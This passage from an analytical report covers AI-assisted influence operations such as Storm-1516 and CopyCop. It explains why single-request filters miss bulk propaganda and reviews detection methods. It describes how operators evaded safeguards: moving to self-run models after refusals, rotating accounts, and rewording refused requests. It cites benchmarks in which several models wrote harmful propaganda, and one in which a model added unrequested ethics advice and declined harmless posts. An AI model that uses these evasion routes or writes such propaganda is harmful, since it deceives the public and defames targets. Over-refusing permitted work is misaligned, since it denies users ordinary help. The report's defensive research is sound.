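The article with the checklist is also an example of hateful text from a bulk operation. It is about associates of the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and it repeatedly hints that a Jewish conspiracy is behind a hidden global network. It says several times that blaming all Jews would be wrong, but then returns to the same suggestion. Icard and colleagues call these disclaimers "figleaves" because they make a prejudiced text look impartial.

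The operators did not ask for antisemitism in any of the checklist's ten instructions. The prejudice probably came from the source, which the model's note describes as an article about an alleged global network. If so, the article was the only hateful part of the request, and the model may have added the disclaimers to soften it. The disclaimers made the text less blunt than the insults in HateBench, but its central idea still demeans Jews.

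Icard and colleagues do not report how many of the other articles contained hateful text, and no other study of the network appears to have counted them. This case shows that a bulk operation published machine-written hateful text, but not how often.

### False accusations, staged videos and forged documents

Reports about Storm-1516 often describe its output simply as AI-generated disinformation. In fact the operators combine several kinds of material, and people make much of it:

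| Material | How the operators make it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten news | A language model rewrites published articles | Makes a site look like a working newspaper and adds a political slant |
| Fabricated stories | People probably write most of them | Accuse a chosen target |
| Staged videos | Amateur actors, or faces and voices generated by AI | Provide a supposed witness |
| Forged documents | Editing of invoices, official papers and screenshots | Provide supposed proof |

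The clearest official record of defamation concerns Robert Habeck, then Germany's vice-chancellor. After the German government collapsed in November 2024, the operators registered German-themed sites and began using them on 6 December. According to the SGDSN report, the first three operations spread false stories, including invented allegations of crimes, about Habeck, who had just become the Green party's leading candidate. In February 2025 the operators shifted to targeting Friedrich Merz, the conservative candidate.

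Allegations like these closely fit the definition of defamation, but nobody has shown that a language model invented them. Recorded Future thinks the Moscow think tank, and sometimes Dougan, prepared most of the targeted stories. AI provided the dozens of apparently ordinary news sites where these stories could appear.

The operators made the staged videos in more varied ways. VIGINUM estimates that more than half of the 77 operations used amateur performers, either on camera or as narrators. One woman who claimed to work in a New York jewellery shop was probably a student recruited in Saint Petersburg. The operators have used AI-generated faces or voices since at least February 2024. In a video from October that year, a man falsely accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for US vice-president, of a crime. He had the name and apparent face of a real former pupil at Walz's school, but the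 operators had probably generated the image without the pupil's involvement.

Forged documents often support false claims about money. In July 2024, the operators circulated a fake invoice to suggest that Ukraine's first lady had bought a luxury car. The invoice contained numerous inconsistencies, according to the SGDSN report. An output filter on a text generator could not have caught an edited invoice or a video of an actor reading a human-written script.

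Human and machine work are not strictly separate. In June 2025, two CopyCop sites published an "exclusive" about a supposed leaked NATO report on Russian plans for a huge attack. One version ended with a note from a language model describing the text as a rewrite with an "objective and factual" tone. So the operators also used a model on a targeted story, though a person may have written the original.

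### How the stories spread

Storm-1516 usually first publishes a fabricated story somewhere other than its own websites. In 45 of the 77 operations VIGINUM studied, the story first appeared on a throwaway social media account, often in the name of a supposed whistleblower. In other cases the operators probably paid an influencer or another outlet to publish it first. They sometimes arranged for foreign news sites to repeat a story so later posts could cite what looked like independent reporting.

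The CopyCop sites can do the same for each other. In June 2025 a site posing as Armenia's Green party accused a French energy company of plotting to bury nuclear waste in an Armenian national park. It cited "French media reports" and linked to an article published two days earlier on a French-themed CopyCop site. Social media accounts that regularly promote CopyCop then spread both stories. The operators created the second source on purpose, whereas four gossip sites might copy a lie about Dora Venning through carelessness.

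Some accounts that spread the stories belong to real pro-Russian influencers, while others are fake. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* found that the operation also used fan accounts for famous political figures, which helped it reach millions of followers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg investigation, counts more than 190 fabricated stories since August 2023, spread mainly through X. That is more than twice VIGINUM's 77, but it covers an additional year and Bloomberg may have counted differently, so it doesn't show that the pace has increased.

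Some of these stories have reached many people. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated DCWeekly's false claim that Ukraine's president had bought yachts. In April 2024, a single post about another invented purchase, of a royal residence in England, received more than 250,000 views in a day.

The rewritten news had received little or no promotion on social media by early June 2024, and Recorded Future found that human-made stories did much better. The count of 19,000 articles is therefore a poor measure of how many people the operation reached. The articles may still have helped by making the site look like a busy newspaper to anyone who followed a link to a fabricated story. Nobody appears to have tested whether that made readers more likely to believe the story.

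## Why do checks on single requests miss bulk operations?

A filter for defamation and hateful text that checked CopyCop's articles one at a time would have passed the one about bicycle thefts. The article complains about the French government, but it doesn't demean a protected group or accuse anyone of a crime, so passing it would have been correct under the filter's policy.

Checks on single requests miss bulk operations for four reasons, though few operations depend on all four. Rewriting an article is an ordinary request, the harm may lie outside the text, the filter keeps no record of earlier requests, and the operator may be using a model that has no filter.

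### Rewriting is ordinary work

Many people ask chatbots to rewrite or translate articles for honest purposes, so a single request is weak evidence of bad intent. Legitimate publishers use AI too. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 17,059 of them (9.1%) as partly or wholly written by AI, nearly as many as the 19,000 articles on CopyCop's early network.

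Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but false alarms can't explain much of the result. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when ChatGPT was brand new. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 flags would be wrong. More importantly, Pangram can't show what the AI did. In the articles it labelled as mixed, about 43% of the total, a reporter may only have asked for help with style. The study therefore shows how common AI-written text is in newspapers, but not how common machine rewriting is.

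The share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. It was 31% for articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, and Russell and colleagues suspect that bilingual local outlets rely on automated translation. Only 7 of the 200 flagged articles they checked by hand disclosed the use of AI. An undisclosed machine translation on an obscure local news site could be CopyCop propaganda, but it could just as well be honest journalism from a small paper.

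A request to rewrite text is no longer ordinary when the text is openly hateful. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that language models asked to edit people's posts sometimes refused when a post contained hate speech or other offensive content. A commercial chatbot would probably also refuse some requests from a bulk operation that fed it crude abuse.

### The harm may lie outside the text

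Suppose an operator gives a chatbot the gossip site's false story about Dora Venning and asks for a version in the style of a local newspaper. A faithful rewrite will pass a filter that compares the answer with its source, because the source supports every sentence.

A filter can also compare the answer with evidence from elsewhere. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* describes a test in which the company added its publisher ratings and records of false claims to commercial language models. It reports that this "completely eliminated" false claims from answers to questions about a set of Russian falsehoods, while ten leading chatbots repeated them in one in five answers. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in its own data, and the test covered falsehoods that had already been identified, whereas a new lie about a bookkeeper would not be in the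 records.

A bulk operation can deceive people even when none of its texts is false or hateful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator in Kenya who had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50. Many praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Any Kenyan might have written one of these posts, so a filter that blocked it would block ordinary political speech. The deception was that one person had ordered all 50 and wanted them to look like a spontaneous public reaction.

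OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives a similar example. Users in Russia had ChatGPT write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an Israeli community of experts. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it examined, all linked to experts on the institute's website, were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. None of the website's articles came from OpenAI's models. A post recommending an article is harmless in itself, and a filter on ChatGPT's answers could not have examined the website or discovered who was behind the posts.

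In other operations, individual texts are harmful on their own. One in Bangladesh used Claude to write at least 300 fabricated stories, and its smears included false claims that political opponents were foreign agents. A better filter could have caught such claims. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the harm from bulk operations is visible in individual texts and how much appears only when someone compares them.

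### A filter that keeps no record

A typical output filter receives one answer, sometimes with the request that led to it, and returns a label without using earlier answers. If an operator requests 70 versions of the same story, the filter checks each one separately.

Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that used Claude to write and rewrite articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Sometimes the operators had Claude rewrite one story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Either version could pass for a partisan newspaper article, and the manipulation becomes obvious only when somebody compares the two.

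Test results also suggest that models handle single requests better than sustained campaigns. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 single requests about elections, half of them harmful and half legitimate, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In simulated conversations that imitated an influence operation step by step, the figures were 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet. The two tests used different requests, so the number of steps may not be the only cause of the drop. Both tests measured the models' own responses, not the performance of a separate filter.

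This weakness comes from the filter's design, and a company can keep its own records. But an account's history is useful only if it covers enough of the operation. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. If the work was spread evenly, each account produced about ten of the 300 false stories. A company's records also cover only activity on its own platform. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after OpenAI passed on a tip about similar activity by a returning user on OpenAI's platform.

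### Models that run without the company's filter

An operator who runs an open-weight model, as CopyCop very likely did, leaves the company's filter behind and has no reason to install another.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a refusal that failed to stop a campaign. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the user came back a few weeks later to edit a report indicating that the campaign had gone ahead, probably with Chinese models running on the operators' own machines. Much of the evidence is the user's own account, though OpenAI's researchers also found posts online with hashtags from that report.

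Many operators still use commercial models, where the company can check their requests, so open-weight models only partly explain why checks miss bulk operations. The nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report all used Claude, though they could have downloaded an open-weight model instead. They included employees of Russian state media and Iranian propaganda institutions.

### The arithmetic of volume

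Even where a filter does run and the text does break its rules, some violations get through, and the number grows in proportion to output:

missed texts = violating texts × (1 − recall)

Llama Guard 4's recall on English text was 69%, so it would miss about 310 of every 1,000 violating texts:

| Violating texts | Missed at 69% recall | Missed at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 310 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 1,000 |
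| 100,000 | 31,000 | 10,000 |

Raising recall from 69% to 90% would be a big improvement, but an operation could still get as much text through by writing about three times as much. A filter that catches 69% of posts is a real obstacle for Venning's former colleague, who wants only one, but an operation that writes 1,000 can lose most of them and still fill a website.

The figure of 310 is only an average. Texts written from the same instructions tend to resemble each other, so a filter might catch nearly all of them or almost none. Recall could also be lower on articles as indirect as the one in which CopyCop hinted at a Jewish conspiracy. But most rewritten news violates no policy on defamation or hate, so an operation produces far fewer violations than articles.

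A lower threshold would catch more harmful text, but it would also block more acceptable text. Even at Llama Guard 4's existing false positive rate of 11%, a filter would wrongly stop nearly 1,900 of the newspapers' 17,059 AI-assisted articles if all of them were acceptable.

### How often models write propaganda when asked

Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) tested a less innocent request than a plain rewrite. In *When Agents Persuade*, they asked three models outright for propaganda, using 1,000 one-sentence claims taken from news articles. A trained classifier labelled 99% of the articles from OpenAI's GPT-4o as propaganda, along with 99% of those from Mistral Small 3 and 77% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1. When the researchers first instructed GPT-4o to be factual and not to write propaganda, the share was still 99%.

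The three models date from July 2024 to January 2025, so these figures describe an older generation. Even then, other models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused the same request. The classifier also measured style rather than truth, so an overheated article about Saudi oil production could count as propaganda without defaming or demeaning anyone.

Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, provide newer figures, from July 2026. They took claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, and kept those that would do serious harm if people believed them and that a fact-check had not found true. They asked 17 models to write social media posts supporting the claims, with four different wordings, none of which mentioned disinformation or where the claim came from. Another language model judged whether each answer repeated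 the claim at full strength or made it worse. It agreed with human labels about 92% of the time. As a control, the researchers asked for posts about harmless political facts:

| Model | Repeated or worsened the harmful claim | Wrote the harmless post as asked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 91% |
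| Gemma 4 31B | 78% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% |

Eight models in NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* showed a similarly wide spread, with vulnerability scores from 5.75% to 80%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the hardest to misuse, but in 30% of cases it also failed to write the harmless post as asked, often because it added advice about journalism ethics. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but in 35% of cases it removed most or all of what made the claim harmful, which a refusal rate alone would not show. Quelle and colleagues used only English, and they could not tell whether a model's caution came from its training or from a filter added by the provider.

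Taken together, the 17 models complied most often with the plainest request, so an operator would not have needed much ingenuity. They complied least often when asked for a rewrite. This is some evidence against the idea that rewriting requests always pass, but the claims tested were chosen because they were harmful, whereas most of CopyCop's source articles were ordinary news.

Developers of open-weight models could train them to resist writing propaganda before release. Jose and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 to prefer neutral writing, and the share of its articles classed as propaganda fell from 77% to 10%. But an operator can choose a different model, such as one of the "uncensored" ones Dougan mentioned.

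### Do filters still raise an operator's costs?

A filter that misses a lot can still be worth having if it wastes operators' time and pushes them towards weaker models. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out how much difference this might make. In the model, a person reviews each draft of a social media post before publication, and the company bans accounts that it catches. The operator stays with the commercial model as long as:

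cost of a ban × chance of detection per draft < cost of a draft × (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ *p*₂

Here *p*₁ is the share of the commercial model's drafts that are usable, and *p*₂ is the same share for an open-weight model. The left side is the expected loss from bans, and the right side is the extra cost of working with a worse model.

Musser's average figures imply that a draft costs about 10 cents, nearly all of it for the reviewer's time, and that recovering from a ban takes about $6.84 worth of work. If the open-weight model produces 90% as many usable drafts, using it is equivalent to adding about 1.1 cents to the cost of each draft. The operator should therefore switch once the company detects more than about one draft in 600, because the average cost of bans per draft then exceeds 1.1 cents. After the switch, better detection doesn't raise the operator's costs any further. For a campaign of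 ten million posts, Musser estimates that monitoring could raise the operator's costs by up to about $3.5 million if there is no usable open-weight model, but by less than $250,000 if there is one that works 90% as well.

The prices and wages behind these estimates are old, but the argument depends mostly on how much worse the alternative model is, and for this kind of work it may be no worse. *DeflectBench* (2026) tested four models on requests for misleading rhetoric. Two refused often and two almost never did. When the first two did comply, they used a different fallacy from the one requested about half the time, while the other two followed instructions more closely. Olejnik used the open-weight Gemma 4 31B to run a simulated information operation, which shifted all three measured outcomes in the intended direction. The audience was also simulated, so this shows that the model could do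 the work, not that it would have persuaded real people.

However, some evidence suggests that self-run models have drawbacks for operators. CopyCop's published articles contained messages from its self-run model about unclear source text, which a commercial model might have avoided. Operators also keep returning to commercial chatbots, and the one in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to do so, which suggests that they see some advantage in them. Musser's $250,000 figure excludes the cost of setting up a model, which is trivial for a military intelligence service but could be too high for a lone operator.

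Refusals can also change what an operation produces. Claude refused to name real people as militants for a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which aimed to have the security forces act against them. It also balked at a fabricated dossier in Malaysia after identifying it as political defamation. Both operators changed their requests and continued their campaigns, but even a partial refusal could matter a great deal to someone the original text would have named.

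Making text more expensive raises only part of an operation's costs. Musser notes that maintaining fake accounts and finding ways to distribute posts may cost more than writing them. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. Much of the difference was probably due to how popular the accounts that published them were.

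## What can catch bulk text that single checks miss?

An operation that writes 1,000 posts still needs accounts, websites and servers. It also needs readers, who mostly arrive through search engines and social media. The companies that control these things can compare many texts at once, which a filter on single answers can't do. They differ in whether they can reach an operator who runs an open-weight model:

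| Who holds the control | What they can compare | Reaches self-run models? |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | All the requests and answers on an account | Only if the operator also uses a commercial model |
| Researchers and rating companies | Many pages from one website | Yes |
| Hosts and domain registrars | Sites with the same servers or registration dates | Yes |
| Search engines and social platforms | Sites and accounts that publish similar material | Yes |

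### Counting flags across an account

A provider can start with the filter it already has. Suppose it runs Llama Guard 4 on an account's last 20 English texts and flags the account for review if the filter flags at least eight of them. If the filter's errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one text makes a mistake on the next no more likely, the chance of flagging the account is:

chance = sum, for k from 8 to 20, of C(20, k) × rᵏ × (1 − r)²⁰⁻ᵏ

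Here *r* is the chance of a flag on each text, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from 20. At Meta's 69% recall, the rule catches 99.8% of accounts whose texts all violate the policy. At Meta's 11% false positive rate, it wrongly flags 0.08% of innocent accounts.

Bulk operations are rare, so even this rule needs people to review the accounts it flags. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an operation. Among a million accounts, the rule would flag nearly all of the 100 that do and about 800 that don't. A team could review those 900 accounts, but if a company suspended them automatically, about eight in nine suspensions would be mistakes.

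The assumption of independent errors is also unrealistic, because texts from one account tend to share a subject, a style and a set of instructions. The first two rows below use Meta's averages, and the 20% and 50% are invented:

| Account | Chance of a flag on each text | Chance of at least 8 flags in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Every text violates the policy | 69% | 99.8% |
| Innocent | 11% | 0.08% |
| Every text violates the policy, but indirectly | 20% | 3% |
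| Innocent, translates reports about hate crimes | 50% | 87% |
| Two texts violate the policy and 18 don't | 69% for the two, 11% for the rest | 0.6% |

An operation whose hateful articles hint at a conspiracy could escape almost every time, and the translator would nearly always be flagged. If one innocent account in ten did this kind of translation and the filter wrongly flagged about 7% of the other innocent accounts' texts, its overall false positive rate would still be 11%. But the rule would flag nearly 9% of innocent accounts, over a hundred times as many as before. In the extreme case, the filter flags either all 20 of an account's texts or none. Pooling then achieves nothing, and the rule catches 69% of violating accounts and wrongly flags 11% of innocent ones.

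The last row is closer to CopyCop, which mixed a few fabricated stories into a mass of rewritten news. If no text violates the policy, as with the 50 Kenyan posts praising a minister, the account is no more likely to reach eight flags than an innocent one. To find such an account, the provider has to compare its texts with each other.

### How model providers find operations

Some of the most useful clues are in the format of the requests, not in hateful or defamatory content. LKM, the French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news sites, required every article from Claude in the same data format, with exact character limits and three or four internal links. The operator in Bangladesh used a program that requested 15 headlines, three fabricated stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Such rigid patterns can link accounts even when the operator keeps switching between them. Anthropic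 has built detection around the patterns in several of its cases, but it has apparently not published how many returning operators this has caught.

Anthropic identified LKM's account during wider research into influence operations in the region. On 11 September 2025, LKM's sites had published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The sites looked independent, but investigators used their shared hosting to link them to a single Claude account. A matching set of 70 accounts on X promoted the articles, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them.

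Most of the articles attracted little visible engagement. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which grades spread from One (a single community on a single platform) to Six. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so LKM apparently kept its access for at least eleven weeks after the near-identical articles appeared.

In another case, OpenAI investigated a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, after a lead from Meta. OpenAI's February 2026 account says the user wrote articles about African politics for Facebook Pages that posed as local news outlets. One Page had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. But real African news websites also published some of the articles, under the name of a Dr Manuel Godsin. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline and no credible evidence that Godsin exists. It rated the operation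 at the low end of Category Four because real news websites had published the articles. Banning the user stopped further work on ChatGPT but could not remove articles that others had already published.

Anthropic learned of only two of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report from outside tips, one through OpenAI and the other through researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. It credits its own detection and investigations for the other seven. Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations, and only one reached Category Four.

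OpenAI has since reported two operations with more impact, one from Iran and one from Russia, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) gives their ratings as 4 and 5 out of 6. The Iranian network used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026). The Russian operation ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for.

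The Russian case also shows why a provider might check more than the text an operation publishes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal progress reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models. A filter for hate and defamation would have found little to flag in these reports, even though they described the whole operation.

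Banned operators often come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. Returning doesn't guarantee an audience, though. An operation that OpenAI first reported in October 2024 had 172 followers on its main X account in August 2025 (OpenAI, 2025).

Account monitoring can't detect an operator who uses only a self-run model, but few organisations are disciplined enough to do that. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement, for example, revealed a campaign that had probably run on local models when they asked ChatGPT to edit a report about it.

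### Judging a whole website

Anyone can examine a published website, whichever model wrote it. He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025), in *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?*, built a detector that judges sites instead of single pages. It works in five steps:

1. Pick pages from the site at random and extract the main text of each.
2. Discard pages that are very short, repeat other pages, or consist mostly of lists, tables or links.
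3. Score each remaining page with Binoculars, an existing detector of machine-written text.
4. Once at least 15 pages have scores, summarise their spread with nine numbers, the deciles, which divide the ranked scores into ten equal groups.
5. Classify the site from those nine numbers.

The researchers tested the detector on 120 sites. Half were company sites and personal blogs written by humans, and the other half were generated by commercial AI website builders. The detector classified every site correctly when it was trained on company sites and tested on personal ones, and vice versa. Many human and machine pages had overlapping scores, so a fixed threshold on single pages made mistakes that disappeared when the detector pooled each site's pages.

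Real websites were harder to separate. The researchers searched Bing for 2,000 titles of how-to articles and found 10,232 sites with at least 15 usable pages. The detector labelled 1,019 of them (almost 10%) as mostly machine-written. Many others fell in between, perhaps because people had written some of the pages. On sites archived entirely before ChatGPT existed, the detector was wrong 1.22% of the time. At that rate, roughly one in nine of the 1,019 labels would be wrong. The detector could not judge about 6,800 other sites because the researchers could not collect 15 usable pages from them, mostly due to access and connection problems.

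This kind of label doesn't show whether a site is harmful. Many of the flagged sites seemed to be generic blogs full of advertisements. If one of them published the false story about Dora Venning, the detector could show that a machine probably wrote the site, but not that she was innocent.

Other detectors look for signs of mass production. In *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism*, Shahriar, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) studied networks of automated sites that imitate local newspapers. Removing near-duplicates eliminated 76% of the sites' 40,000 articles from 2021 to 2023, but only about 10% of articles from real local papers. The automated articles were also shorter, averaging about 9 sentences, compared with 23 in the real papers.

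A classifier trained on the remaining articles reached an F1 of 0.89. The researchers then had language models rewrite the automated articles to look more like good journalism, and tested the classifier again:

| Test articles | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original automated articles | 0.89 |
| Rewritten by small open-weight models | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Rewritten by Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.50 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 0.48 |
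| Rewritten, after retraining the classifier on rewritten articles | about 0.75 |

In the worst case, F1 fell by about 40 points, from 0.89 to roughly 0.49, which the study describes as a fall of up to 40%. Retraining the classifier recovered much of the loss and lowered its score on the original articles by only one to three points, but it will probably need retraining again whenever operators change models. The open-weight models reduced its score less, but they are now old and had at most 8 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence that self-run models are easier to detect.

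This classifier judged one article at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how well pooling works on rewritten articles. It was also designed to detect patterns typical of automated local news, while He and colleagues looked for machine-written prose. Rewriting an article could make it harder for this classifier to detect but easier for He and colleagues' method. No published test appears to have run both on the same sites.

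NewsGuard already combines automatic detection with human review in a system it announced in March (NewsGuard, 2026). Pangram's detector finds news sites with a substantial amount of AI-written text, and analysts then check that each site doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI and that an ordinary reader would assume people wrote it. The system had identified 3,006 such sites, 358 of which NewsGuard linked to Storm-1516. This is good evidence that site-level detection can find sites whose operators very likely run their own model.

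The human review matters because real newspapers also publish AI-written text and seldom disclose it. NewsGuard sells the list to advertisers so they can keep their ads off these sites. Losing ad income could close a site run for profit, but it would have little effect on one financed by the Russian state.

### Hosts, search engines and social platforms

A web host can shut down a site and a domain registrar can suspend its address, but neither step achieves much against an operator with copies ready. Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* reports that when one of the network's sites goes offline, mirrored copies appear elsewhere, often in the same ranges of internet addresses. Hosts can search those ranges to find the copies. Recorded Future advises governments to watch new registrations and hosting for clusters of fake news sites before they attract readers.

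Such clusters can be easy to spot. CopyCop's operators acquired many of their addresses within days, and LKM registered its sites within ten weeks. But honest companies also register many addresses at once, so a cluster is only a reason to look more closely. There is little published evidence about what happens after a cluster is noticed. The CopyCop sites that Icard and colleagues studied have all closed, but the operators may have abandoned them.

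Search engines can rank such sites lower. LKM designed its articles partly to improve its sites' search rankings, so a lower ranking could have reduced its readership. He et al. found no statistically significant evidence that Bing ranked mostly machine-written sites below others. Demoting every mostly machine-written site would also hide small newspapers that publish honest machine translations. Search engines would do better to demote only those that are also deceptive, though deception takes more work to establish.

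Social platforms control much of an operation's reach. In one batch of AI-written posts that OpenAI traced, the most popular received over 150,000 views on an X account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular received 57 on an account with 827. Removing the larger account would have reduced the operation's readership far more than blocking any one of the posts.

Platforms can also act against operators who never use a commercial model. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement reported that within days platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Japan's prime minister. That number comes from the operators, but they had little reason to exaggerate their own failure. The posts that OpenAI could still find had almost no engagement.

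### Watermarks and provenance labels

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds while the model writes. In one well-known design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and the software makes the model slightly favour one half, called green. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens:

*z* = (*G* − *T* ÷ 2) ÷ √(*T* ÷ 4)

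Here *T* is the number of tokens, *G* is the number of green ones, and *z* measures how far *G* is above what chance would produce. Suppose 60% of the tokens are green. A 20-token post then has 12 green tokens and a *z* of 0.9, which is too low to indicate a watermark. Fifty such posts have 600 green tokens out of 1,000 and a *z* of 6.3, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion. Watermarks are therefore better for detecting bulk operations than single posts, as long as someone collects the posts and has the key.

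The main weakness of watermarking is that most of the pattern disappears if a second model without a watermark rewrites or translates the text, and rewriting is routine in these operations. People who run an open-weight model can also leave the watermark out, because they control the software that would add it. A watermark identifies only the model, so it would appear in a newspaper's honest translation as well as in propaganda.

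A provenance label is a signed record of who made a file and with which tools. Software can check the signature and detect later changes. But copying the words into a new page does not carry the label over, and a missing label proves little because most legitimate text has none. Labels may be more useful for confirming that text is genuine. If Euromaidan Press signed its articles, the fake copy of its site could not reproduce the signature, though this would help only readers whose software checked for one.

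Neither method works on people determined to hide their use of AI. The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure of AI use, but He and colleagues point out that websites rarely disclose it. The user behind the Godsin articles sometimes told ChatGPT to avoid a punctuation mark that readers associate with AI. Somebody had deleted the marks from one published article, which left the text garbled.

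### Surveillance, mistaken bans and missing evidence

To judge an account over time, a company has to keep its users' conversations and sometimes read them. Anthropic's report describes operators' staff contracts and planning documents, and quotes the Bangladeshi operator's private remark that "no one knows the news is fake". Few people will object to such monitoring in a case of deliberate fraud, but it also covers reporters investigating a minister or dissidents planning a protest, who may use the same chatbot. Companies also pass on what they find. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI shared information about both false-front operations with the authorities. Users have to trust the company to judge well which accounts to investigate and report.

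Newsrooms and translators face the greatest risk of a mistaken ban because much of their work resembles a bulk operation, with fixed formats, character limits and several versions of one story. A marketing agency's work can look even more similar, since the Kenyan operator used the same template to promote retail brands as to praise the minister. Human review and appeals should catch some of the mistakes, but neither company appears to have published how many accounts it wrongly bans.

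Operators can also use takedowns against their critics. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that colleagues had provoked a dissident on X into arguing, then filed thousands of complaints about the replies. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent the complaints, but X had restricted the dissident's account by late November 2025. The same user described a plan, never completed, to get a platform to remove content by giving it forged American court documents. Platforms that act quickly on abuse reports are easier to misuse in this way.

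There is little outside evidence that these controls reduce harm. The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its cases are notable rather than typical. The companies themselves also rate the operations, although they can't directly follow a text after it leaves their service. Anthropic says it stopped LKM before the network could build a real audience, but most of the content in Anthropic's other cases drew little or no real engagement either, so LKM might have failed without a ban. No independent study appears to have tracked an operation's output before and after its operators lost their accounts.
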